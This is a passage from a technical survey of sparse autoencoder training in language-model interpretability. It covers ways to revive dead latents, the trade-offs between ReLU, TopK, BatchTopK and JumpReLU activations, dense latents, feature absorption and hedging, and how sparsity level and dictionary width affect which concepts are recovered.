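The revived latent now has a larger pre-activation than the east latent, so it fires instead and the ordinary loss trains it. Since k = 1, it has to reconstruct the whole input alone, so further training turns it toward (1, 3) rather than toward the original error, which pointed due north. The reconstruction loss and the sparsity level therefore determine the latent's final direction, although AuxK determined where it revived.

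Resampling on the same input would set the decoder vector to (0.32, 0.95), the direction of x, in one step. With an encoder row of length 0.2, the latent's pre-activation would be 0.63. That is high enough for the latent to fire under a ReLU, the activation function for which Bricken and colleagues designed resampling, but too low to displace the east latent under TopK.

### The pre-activation penalty

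JumpReLU SAEs set any pre-activation below a learned threshold to zero. For these, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2025 introduced a small penalty on latents that do not fire:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - a_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

Here θ_i is the latent's threshold. (Anthropic's printed formula uses the activation f_i instead of a_i, but the name "pre-act loss" implies the pre-activation.) The weight λ_P is only 3 × 10⁻⁶ because the penalty applies on every input where a latent doesn't fire. A latent that fires once in 100,000 inputs is penalized 99,999 times for each firing, with a total weight of about 0.3.

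Unlike the other remedies, this penalty does not include the reconstruction error. On each input x on which a latent does not fire, it moves the latent's encoder row slightly in the direction of x and lowers its threshold, whether or not the SAE reconstructs x well. Over many inputs, these updates move the row roughly in the direction of the average activation vector. The penalty therefore makes latents easier to activate without directing them toward anything the dictionary has missed, and the ordinary loss shapes them once they fire.

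Anthropic found the penalty extremely helpful but published no death rates and did not test its choices extensively. The same recipe sets the encoder biases from a sample of data so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training, which Anthropic also considers important for avoiding dead latents.

### Latents that fire too rarely

Ayonrinde suspected that many revived latents remained underused, and extended AuxK to latents that are not yet dead. The method needs an estimate of how often each latent ought to fire. In the public SAEs of Gao and colleagues, firing rates approximately follow a Zipf distribution, the pattern that word frequencies follow in ordinary text. If latents are ranked by how often they fire, the rate at rank i is proportional to

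$$\frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

with α about 1 and β about 6.8 for SAEs on GPT-2. The latent ranked 20,000th should thus fire about half as often as the one ranked 10,000th. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is among the least active quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. The auxiliary loss then trains dying latents to reconstruct the error, just as AuxK trains dead ones.

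Ayonrinde also proposed Feature Choice SAEs, in which each latent selects a set number of tokens from every batch. This forces every latent to fire and prevents any from dying, so a death rate of zero is not evidence that each latent has learned a concept.

The Zipf-based loss assumes that concepts follow a frequency curve taken from the latents of earlier SAEs, not from the network under study. If the network has more very rare concepts than the curve allows, the loss treats the latents that represent them as failures and trains them to reduce other errors instead. Ayonrinde reported fewer dead latents with the new loss but did not check whether the revived latents represent anything different.

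### What current training code uses

Recent work mostly uses AuxK for TopK-style dictionaries and the pre-activation penalty for JumpReLU. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both to train cross-layer transcoders on the language model Qwen3-8B, each with about 1.2 million latents. These relatives of SAEs read the input of each MLP layer and reconstruct the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The TopK versions used AuxK with the usual weight of 1/32, and about 3% of their latents were dead at the end of training. The JumpReLU version used Anthropic's penalty at its recommended weight, and 41% of its latents were dead.

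That gap does not show that AuxK is the better remedy, because the activation functions and sparsity penalties also differed. Zhuo and colleagues found that many JumpReLU latents die if sparsity increases too quickly. Their transcoders have no bias terms, so they could not use Anthropic's method of setting the encoder biases from data.

Some recent SAEs use no method to revive dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) treat the auxiliary loss as optional and note that standard ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty typically omit it.

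### What revived latents represent

All of these remedies except the pre-activation penalty send latents to whatever the current dictionary reconstructs badly. A large reconstruction error can come from rare concepts, since common ones have the most influence on the loss and an SAE should learn them first. It can also come from unusually long activation vectors, noise, or structure that a few directions cannot capture, so revived latents may not represent rare concepts.

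AuxK does little to favour a clean concept over these alternatives. It may use 512 dead latents to reconstruct the error on one input, while the main reconstruction might use 32. Each dead latent can therefore reconstruct a small part of the error without matching a concept. The sparsity limit applies to these latents only after they start firing.

There is good evidence that a latent can fire occasionally and still represent nothing useful. Bricken and colleagues found a large group of latents that fired on roughly one token in 10 million, and they could interpret almost none of these latents. With longer training, more of them stopped firing altogether. Neel Nanda thought that the encoder direction shared by such latents reflected something true about the model.

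Anthropic's February 2024 update offers a different explanation. A few of the language model's neurons are weakly active on all inputs, so any latent can use them as an extra negative bias. When the gradient repeatedly lowers a latent's activation, its encoder weights become concentrated on these neurons. Latents that never learn a useful direction therefore end up with nearly the same encoder row in every run, while their decoder vectors look random. If this is correct, these latents recur because training fails in the same way each time. Reviving a dead latent could then turn it into one of these, which would lower the count of dead latents without adding a useful one.

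Evidence that resampling creates duplicate latents is also indirect. Anthropic's April 2024 update says that its 2023 training setup, which included resampling, often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in large dictionaries. Resampling could have caused the duplicates by starting several latents on similar inputs, but the update's new recipe changed many things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

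Dead latents seem to reduce the number of concepts an SAE recovers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. One type, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input independently. It recovered features best overall but did worse at low L0, apparently because of dead latents. Giving each portion its own auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

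Nobody appears to have studied what revived latents in particular represent. Studies of these methods count dead latents and measure the loss, but do not track revived latents separately. We therefore don't know whether revived latents are rarer, harder to interpret or less likely to recur with a new seed than latents that never died. Resampling might make dictionaries less repeatable than AuxK does, because it adds random draws during training and AuxK does not. One could test this by training SAEs from the same starting weights with each method, marking each latent when it revives and comparing the marked latents with known features at the end. The test could use the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, on which training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

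## Choosing the activation function: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU

The activation function determines which of the encoder's pre-activations reach the decoder. ReLU keeps every positive one, and TopK keeps the k largest on each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, so that k latents are active per token on average. JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold learned separately for each latent.

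Here is what each function does to the same six pre-activations:

| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| ReLU | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU threshold | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

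In the BatchTopK row, the batch contains one other token, with pre-activations 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 3.0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.7, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. JumpReLU drops latent 2, with a pre-activation of 1.5, but keeps latent 4, with a pre-activation of 0.4, because latent 2 has a higher threshold.

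### Shrinkage under ReLU

The sparsity penalty in ReLU SAEs, known as the L1 penalty, makes activations too small. Suppose the input is a·d, where d is the decoder vector of a single latent and has length 1. The correct activation is a. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept at strength 4 loses 5% of its activation, one at strength 0.5 loses 40%, and one below 0.2 disappears. The decoder cannot compensate with a longer vector, since its length is fixed. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

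Gao and colleagues measured activation shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then adjusting the activations to minimize reconstruction error. The adjustment raised activations on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. It closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two, so ReLU must have some other disadvantage.

A likely candidate is interference. In the pentagon of the first section, a feature at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 stops a ReLU latent from activating on this interference, but it also lowers the latent's activation on its own feature from 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the 0.31 and leave the 1 unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to motivate JumpReLU.

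Gated SAEs, an earlier solution, use one part of the encoder to determine which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly they activate. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report that this solves shrinkage and needs half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction. If the two parts share their weights, a gated SAE computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE, though it trains with a different loss.

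### TopK gives every token the same budget

TopK fixes the number of active latents at k, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Dropping the penalty removes the cause of shrinkage and leaves reconstruction error as the main loss. TopK may also make latents cleaner by ignoring small activations. Gao and colleagues generated short token patterns as explanations of latents and used them to predict where the latents fire. At similar L0, the patterns' recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, and their precision was at least 0.9 times as high.

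The disadvantage of TopK is that every token gets the same number of latents. In the example above, it drops an activation of 0.9 on the first token while keeping one of 0.3 on the second. TopK must still use k latents on a token with little content, and on a token with more than k concepts it must omit some or represent several with one latent. The next section covers what happens when k is wrong for the data.

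TopK dictionaries also adapt to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became substantially worse. They prevented this by adding a second reconstruction loss, with four times as many active latents and an eighth of the weight, but this made reconstruction slightly worse at the original k.

Once a TopK SAE is trained, removing its fixed budget of active latents per input barely affects reconstruction. When *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) replaced TopK with a fixed threshold that kept the average number of active latents at 64, explained variance fell only from 0.858 to 0.851. If the budget affects which concepts an SAE finds, it probably does so by shaping the dictionary during training.

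### BatchTopK moves the budget between tokens

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, limit the number of active latents across a batch rather than for each token. With n tokens in a batch, the SAE keeps the n × k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In one of their SAEs, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that begins each text, whose activation vector contains little information.

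This makes a token's latents depend on whatever else is in the batch, which would be awkward for anyone using the SAE. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\text{smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps}\big]$$

The batch in the example would contribute 0.7 to this average. At inference, a BatchTopK SAE is thus a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold.

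Because BatchTopK compares activations across tokens, the length of a token's activation vector can affect how many latents it gets. If all biases are zero, making the second token's vector four times as long makes its pre-activations four times as large, so they become 2.8, 1.2, 0.4 and so on. The four largest in the batch are then 3.0, 2.8, 1.5 and 1.2, so the second token gains a latent and the first loses one, though neither vector's direction has changed. TopK would select the same latents as before because the ranking within each token stays the same. Scaling every input to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, also avoids the problem.

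### JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent

For a pre-activation z and a threshold θ, the function is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\, H(z - \theta)$$

H is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The loss in *Jumping Ahead* penalizes the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(a_i - \theta_i)$$

This L0 penalty is the same for weak and strong activations, so it causes no shrinkage. For the single latent considered above, staying active adds λ to the loss, while switching off adds a² to the squared error. The best threshold is therefore √λ, and any activation above it keeps its full value.

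Ordinary gradient descent cannot find this threshold. On any one input, moving θ slightly changes nothing unless it crosses the pre-activation, at which point the output jumps. The slope is zero everywhere else, so θ would never move. But the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because raising θ a little switches off a small share of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its gradient, which one can write as

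$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \mid a_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here Δ_i is the increase in squared error from switching the latent off, and p_i(θ_i) is the density of its pre-activations at the threshold. If the latent reduces the error by less than λ when its pre-activation is near the threshold, the gradient is negative, so training raises the threshold.

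To estimate this from a batch, they use a straight-through estimator, which computes the true function on the forward pass and substitutes an artificial slope on the backward pass:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) \rightarrow -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right) \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} H(z - \theta) \rightarrow -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

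K is a kernel, here a rectangle equal to 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere. Its width ε is 0.001, for inputs normalized to a mean square of 1. A wider kernel biases the estimate, and a narrower one makes it noisier.

When the threshold θ is 0.5, only pre-activations between 0.4995 and 0.5005 affect it. If one input in 10,000 falls in that window, most batches of 4,096 inputs contain none. This may help explain why the method can be slow. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original version needs about 2 billion tokens, and that during roughly the first billion, L0 barely falls and raising the penalty seems to have no effect.

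In the original JumpReLU, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder learn only from the reconstruction error. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe also lets gradients pass through the threshold to the other weights. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used that recipe with a kernel width of 2.0. This isn't directly comparable with the original's 0.001 unless the inputs have the same scale. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, a wide range of penalties led to an L0 near the true one.

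A practical complaint about JumpReLU is that λ sets L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular L0 takes several training runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose an alternative penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target L0.

### What each function assumes about concepts

The functions differ in what a latent's pre-activation has to exceed:

| | A latent fires if its pre-activation exceeds | Active latents per token |
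|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Zero | Variable |
| TopK | All but the k − 1 largest others on that token | Exactly k |
| BatchTopK | A cutoff shared by all latents and tokens | Variable, k on average |
| JumpReLU | The latent's own threshold | Variable |

TopK suits data in which every token contains about the same number of concepts. It also favours concepts with large activations, since a concept that is always weak will often fall outside the top k on tokens with many concepts. BatchTopK lets the number of concepts vary between tokens, but needs activation strengths to be comparable across concepts and tokens. JumpReLU can give a weak concept a lower threshold, but its sparsity penalty adds the same λ for every active latent, so representing a concept that barely affects the reconstruction may still increase the loss.

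Choosing an activation function also means assuming something about the shape of concepts in activation space. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, examine the region where a latent fires. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can match a concept exactly only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that such a boundary separates it from all others. For TopK, the region depends on the competing latents and consists of wedges, or pyramids in higher dimensions, which suit concepts that differ in angle.

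Suppose a network represents "small", "medium" and "large" as points 1, 2 and 3 units along a single direction. A latent that fires on one side of a flat boundary can't fire on "medium" without also firing on "small" or "large". TopK without biases can't isolate "medium" either, because the latents rank in the same order at all three points. Hewitt's steering vector produced different tasks at different strengths, which suggests that language models may contain this kind of structure.

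### Tests on data that break the assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in two dimensions, treating each cluster as a concept. They placed some clusters far from the origin and others closer in, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a concept's points that a latent detects with the share of its detections that are correct. ReLU and JumpReLU scored a perfect 1 on a separable cluster but at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

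Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with similar total variance but spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. For example, it passed 80% on the 6-dimensional cluster at k = 8. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80% on nearly every cluster across the sparsity settings.

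The same differences appeared, though less clearly, in trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, different parts of speech needed different values of k, and the best sparsity level for ReLU and JumpReLU also varied by part of speech. Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to distance from a learned point instead of to a direction. On images from ten classes, processed by the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best single-latent detectors, with perfect scores for some classes, such as French horns and gas pumps.

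These experiments show that the choice of function can hide a concept, but they don't measure how often this happens in a language model. Each input in the experiments contained only one concept, whereas a token in a language model probably contains many. A token with one large concept may therefore need about as many latents as a token with several small ones, which would make a fixed k less harmful than the cluster experiment suggests. Still, BatchTopK activated anywhere from 1 to more than 80 latents per token, which suggests that tokens differ a good deal in how many they need.

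### Latents that fire on many tokens

Both TopK and JumpReLU produce some dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more dense latents with either function than in gated SAEs. JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. Dense latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, which could still be nearly 80 latents. If each fired on a tenth of tokens, 80 latents would account for 8 of the active latents on an average token, a noticeable share when L0 is below 100.

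Dense latents tend to be hard to interpret, so researchers suspected that they were artifacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Dense latents appeared as before when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, so dense latents evidently come from something in the activations.

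Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder rows and decoder vectors, including most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. Latent activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues found these pairs in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

They interpreted some of the dense latents in the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope:

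- Position latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some latents in the last layers affect how uncertain the model's prediction is. Removing one pair lowered the entropy of the output, and most of this effect vanished when the team froze the model's final normalization step.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a certain letter. They make up 20% of the dense latents in one late layer.
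- Context-binding latents seem to stand for different ideas in different texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues steered the model with the context-binding latents and asked a language model which latent's examples the output resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the language model judged 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. If these latents have no fixed meaning, no single written explanation can describe them, however well the SAE has captured the direction.

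More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Some may be arbitrary combinations of real dense features, because when several quantities are present on nearly every token, sparsity gives little reason to prefer one set of axes over another, just as the compass data gave no reason to prefer dictionary A. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* supports this. It reports that changing the seed changes the individual latents but not the subspace they span.

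This complicates attempts to remove dense latents with an extra penalty. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that splitting dense latents into rarer ones could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the network. It is also unclear which part of JumpReLU training favours dense latents. In a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the method's developers guessed that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 would produce fewer of them, but the team had not checked. The change did make reconstruction worse at a given sparsity.

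### Rare latents, splitting and absorption

It is less clear which function is better at finding rare concepts. JumpReLU can lower the threshold of a rare latent, but a latent that rarely fires provides few examples for learning that threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few latents that fired less than once in 10 million tokens with either JumpReLU or TopK. However, Zhuo and colleagues found that far more latents died with JumpReLU in their cross-layer transcoders. Neither result shows what the surviving latents represent.

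A broad concept can also go missing when narrower latents take its place. Feature splitting replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Absorption is less visible. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for "starts with S" that fires on 95% of the right tokens but fails on an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents already include that information. Training for sparsity encourages this because one latent then fires where two otherwise would.

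SAEBench compared more than 200 SAEs across seven designs. ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption scores, and Matryoshka SAEs, which combined nested training with BatchTopK, had the best. For the other designs, absorption worsened as dictionaries grew, whichever activation function they used. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting explains this. Changing the loss seems to reduce absorption more than choosing between TopK and JumpReLU.

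ReLU also did worse than the other designs on three tests of whether latents separate related concepts, but two of these tests are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal can fall as an SAE trains longer. Targeted Probe Perturbation is the class-removal test on which whitening greatly raised ReLU's score. The third test, RAVEL, changes one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same. Chanin found that RAVEL has a small but real overall ability to distinguish similar SAEs.

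In the largest dictionaries, however, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting labelled concepts with a single latent, though the differences were small. Chanin found that two scores must differ by about 0.035 to rule out evaluation noise, and that a different one of four similar SAEs scored best under each of three training seeds.

### Which differences remain at equal L0

In 2024, researchers compared activation functions mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0. TopK beat ReLU on GPT-2 and roughly matched gated SAEs. JumpReLU then matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B, and BatchTopK beat TopK on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but Bussmann and colleagues trained for only 1 billion tokens, about half as many as the original JumpReLU method reportedly requires.

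Most of these gaps depend on L0. In SAEBench, the designs differ clearly in reconstruction when L0 is below 100, with BatchTopK best, then TopK and JumpReLU, and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most are about equal, though ReLU is still worse. Interpretability scores differ little. In *Jumping Ahead*, five people rated 405 latents from JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs with similar L0, and the ratings were much the same for all three.

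JumpReLU seems to have an advantage over BatchTopK at high L0. *Sparse but Wrong* trained both on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They behaved alike at low L0, but at high L0, small groups of JumpReLU latents were much better at detecting labelled concepts. The paper attributes this to BatchTopK's single shared threshold, which can be too low for some latents and too high for others. In support of this, the JumpReLU thresholds spread further apart as L0 rose. However, the training losses also differed, and only JumpReLU could adjust its thresholds by gradient descent.

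Such differences in training can outweigh the activation function. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed latents that respond to a single token and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Among SAEs of the same width on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, removing JumpReLU latents did slightly more damage than removing TopK latents, although comparing SAEs across different models had given the opposite result. The difference was larger between two JumpReLU SAEs with different training recipes, which had median damages of 2.06 and 0.51 on a logarithmic scale.

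All of these comparisons score each dictionary separately, and as in the compass example, dictionaries with equal scores can contain different latents. To test whether TopK and JumpReLU find the same concepts, one would have to train both from the same starting weights, on the same data and to the same L0, then match their latents one by one. Some latents will differ even between two runs with the same function, so the test would also need pairs of TopK runs and pairs of JumpReLU runs as a baseline.

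## Setting the sparsity level and the dictionary size

The sparsity level and the number of latents affect which concepts an SAE finds as well as how accurately it reconstructs activations. An SAE tends to merge features if too few latents can fire at once or the dictionary is too narrow, and it breaks general concepts into pieces if the dictionary is too wide.

### Too few active latents

Suppose a network has a feature for French and a feature for legal text. They point at right angles and have strength 1 when present. An SAE has two latents, no biases and encoder rows equal to its decoder vectors, but only one latent can fire on each input. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE misses half of what is there whenever it gets a French legal text. Turning the French latent toward "legal" by an angle θ changes the average squared error to

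$$P_{\text{alone}} \sin^2\theta + P_{\text{both}}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

where P_alone is the share of inputs with French but not legal text, and P_both is the share with both. The error is smallest when tan 2θ = 2P_both / P_alone. With the shares below, θ is 38°.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Squared error, separate latents | Squared error, French latent turned by 38° |
|---|---|---|---|
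| French only | 20% | 0 | 0.38 |
| Legal only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Training therefore favours the mixed latent. Turning the legal latent toward "French" would work equally well, so the starting weights could determine which of the two becomes a mixture. If both latents could fire, the separate dictionary would have no error.

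*Sparse but Wrong* proves a general version of this for TopK SAEs without biases. If some inputs contain more than k features, the dictionary with one latent per feature is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. In one experiment, inputs contained two of five features on average, and training began at the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8. The latents for four of the features each gained a small component of the fifth, which was positive when the fifth feature was positively correlated with the other four and negative when it was negatively correlated with them. The paper gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative component of "Harry Potter".

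Uncorrelated features did not mix in this experiment, although the proof implies that they should whenever they appear together. This is probably because the trained SAEs had biases, which can supply an uncorrelated feature's average contribution.

### Too many active latents

A loose limit causes a different problem. Suppose the compass data from the first section contain only north, east, south and west. With a limit of one active latent, only dictionary A reconstructs all four points exactly. With a limit of two, dictionary B does too, since it can build north from northeast and northwest, so reconstruction error no longer favors A.

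*Sparse but Wrong* compared the two errors on synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned every feature correctly. With L0 at 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. With L0 at 5, every latent was affected.

L0 early in training also mattered. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect ones. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe raises the sparsity penalty gradually from zero, so L0 falls toward its final value, which is the safer direction.

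### Choosing L0 for a real model

Nobody knows how many features a language model has active on a token, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect test. One trains SAEs at several values of L0 and computes the average absolute cosine similarity between their decoder vectors:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert d_i \cdot d_j \rvert$$

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their vectors become more alike and c_dec rises. On the synthetic data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0.

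The paper applied the test to BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents also had their best average performance, across more than 100 tasks, at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs in the paper's survey have an L0 below 100, which suggests that they mix features.

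This also weakens some of the comparisons between activation functions in the previous section. On the synthetic data with an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction at a low L0 can therefore favour the wrong dictionary, and the SAEBench designs differ most in reconstruction below an L0 of 100.

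The test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best L0. In one layer of Gemma, c_dec was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. The justification for the test also assumes that the true features are perpendicular. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, the dictionary with the lowest c_dec may not be the correct one.

The correct L0 may also differ between concepts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured how well single Gemma Scope latents identify a word's first letter. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z scored best at the lowest L0. The average score peaked at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half, well below 200. Differences between the tests may explain part of that gap, because *Sparse but Wrong* let some of its classifiers combine 16 latents.

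The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. When *Sparse but Wrong* trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input. Even at this L0, the latents contained traces of the features that had no latent of their own.

### Splitting and absorption in wide dictionaries

Wider SAEs often show feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Chanin and colleagues found separate Gemma Scope latents for tokens that begin with "L" and tokens that begin with "l".

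To measure splitting, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever another latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised it by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. Splitting was more common at low L0. Splitting does little harm if the resulting latents are easy to find, since one can use both L latents together.

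Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion", and the two features are at right angles with strength 1. If each latent matches its feature, both fire on "lion" and their activations sum to 2. But the lion latent's decoder vector could point halfway between the two features. That latent would then reconstruct the input alone, with an activation of 1.41. A negative "lion" component in the L latent's encoder row would stop it from firing on "lion" without affecting other L words. Reconstruction would stay perfect, and both L0 and the sparsity penalty would fall. Absorption also occurs in BatchTopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty, because it frees a latent to reconstruct something else.

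Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. A "starts with S" latent with an F1 score of 0.81 did not fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent was only a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of that direction as the "starts with S" latent normally would. Removing the "short" latent made the model much less likely to answer S. Removing only the part of it outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

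To measure absorption, they take the words whose first letter a linear classifier can identify from the model's activations. The absorption rate is the share of these words for which the letter's own latents don't activate and a single other latent, partly aligned with the letter's direction, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and the rate rose with both width and sparsity. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the letter's latent still activates weakly.

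### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but leaves more features without a latent of their own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that the remaining latents take on parts of the missing features. They trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features. The main feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the second appeared only alongside it, in a fifth of those inputs. The latent learned mostly the main feature, but its cosine similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the main one. With P_alone at 0.20 and P_both at 0.05, the formula for the French latent predicts nearly the same ratio, 0.24.

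With a single latent and two independent features, the latent matched the main feature exactly and the decoder bias contained the other. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent also contained a negative component of the other feature. Adding a second latent removed the mixing when the features were merely correlated, but led to absorption when one feature appeared only with the other.

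To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy, both on the same 250 million tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( \lVert P_{\text{new}}\, \delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\, \delta_i \rVert \big)$$

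Here δ_i is the difference between old latent i's decoder vectors in the two SAEs, P_new projects it onto the span of the 64 new decoder vectors, and P_rand projects it onto the span of 64 random ones.

On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was far higher at widths of 4,096 latents and below, but it stayed above zero at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536. In a separate case study, a single latent added to the dictionary came to represent CSS style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

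Absorption thus gets worse as the dictionary grows, and hedging gets worse as it shrinks. Changing the width trades one error for the other.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

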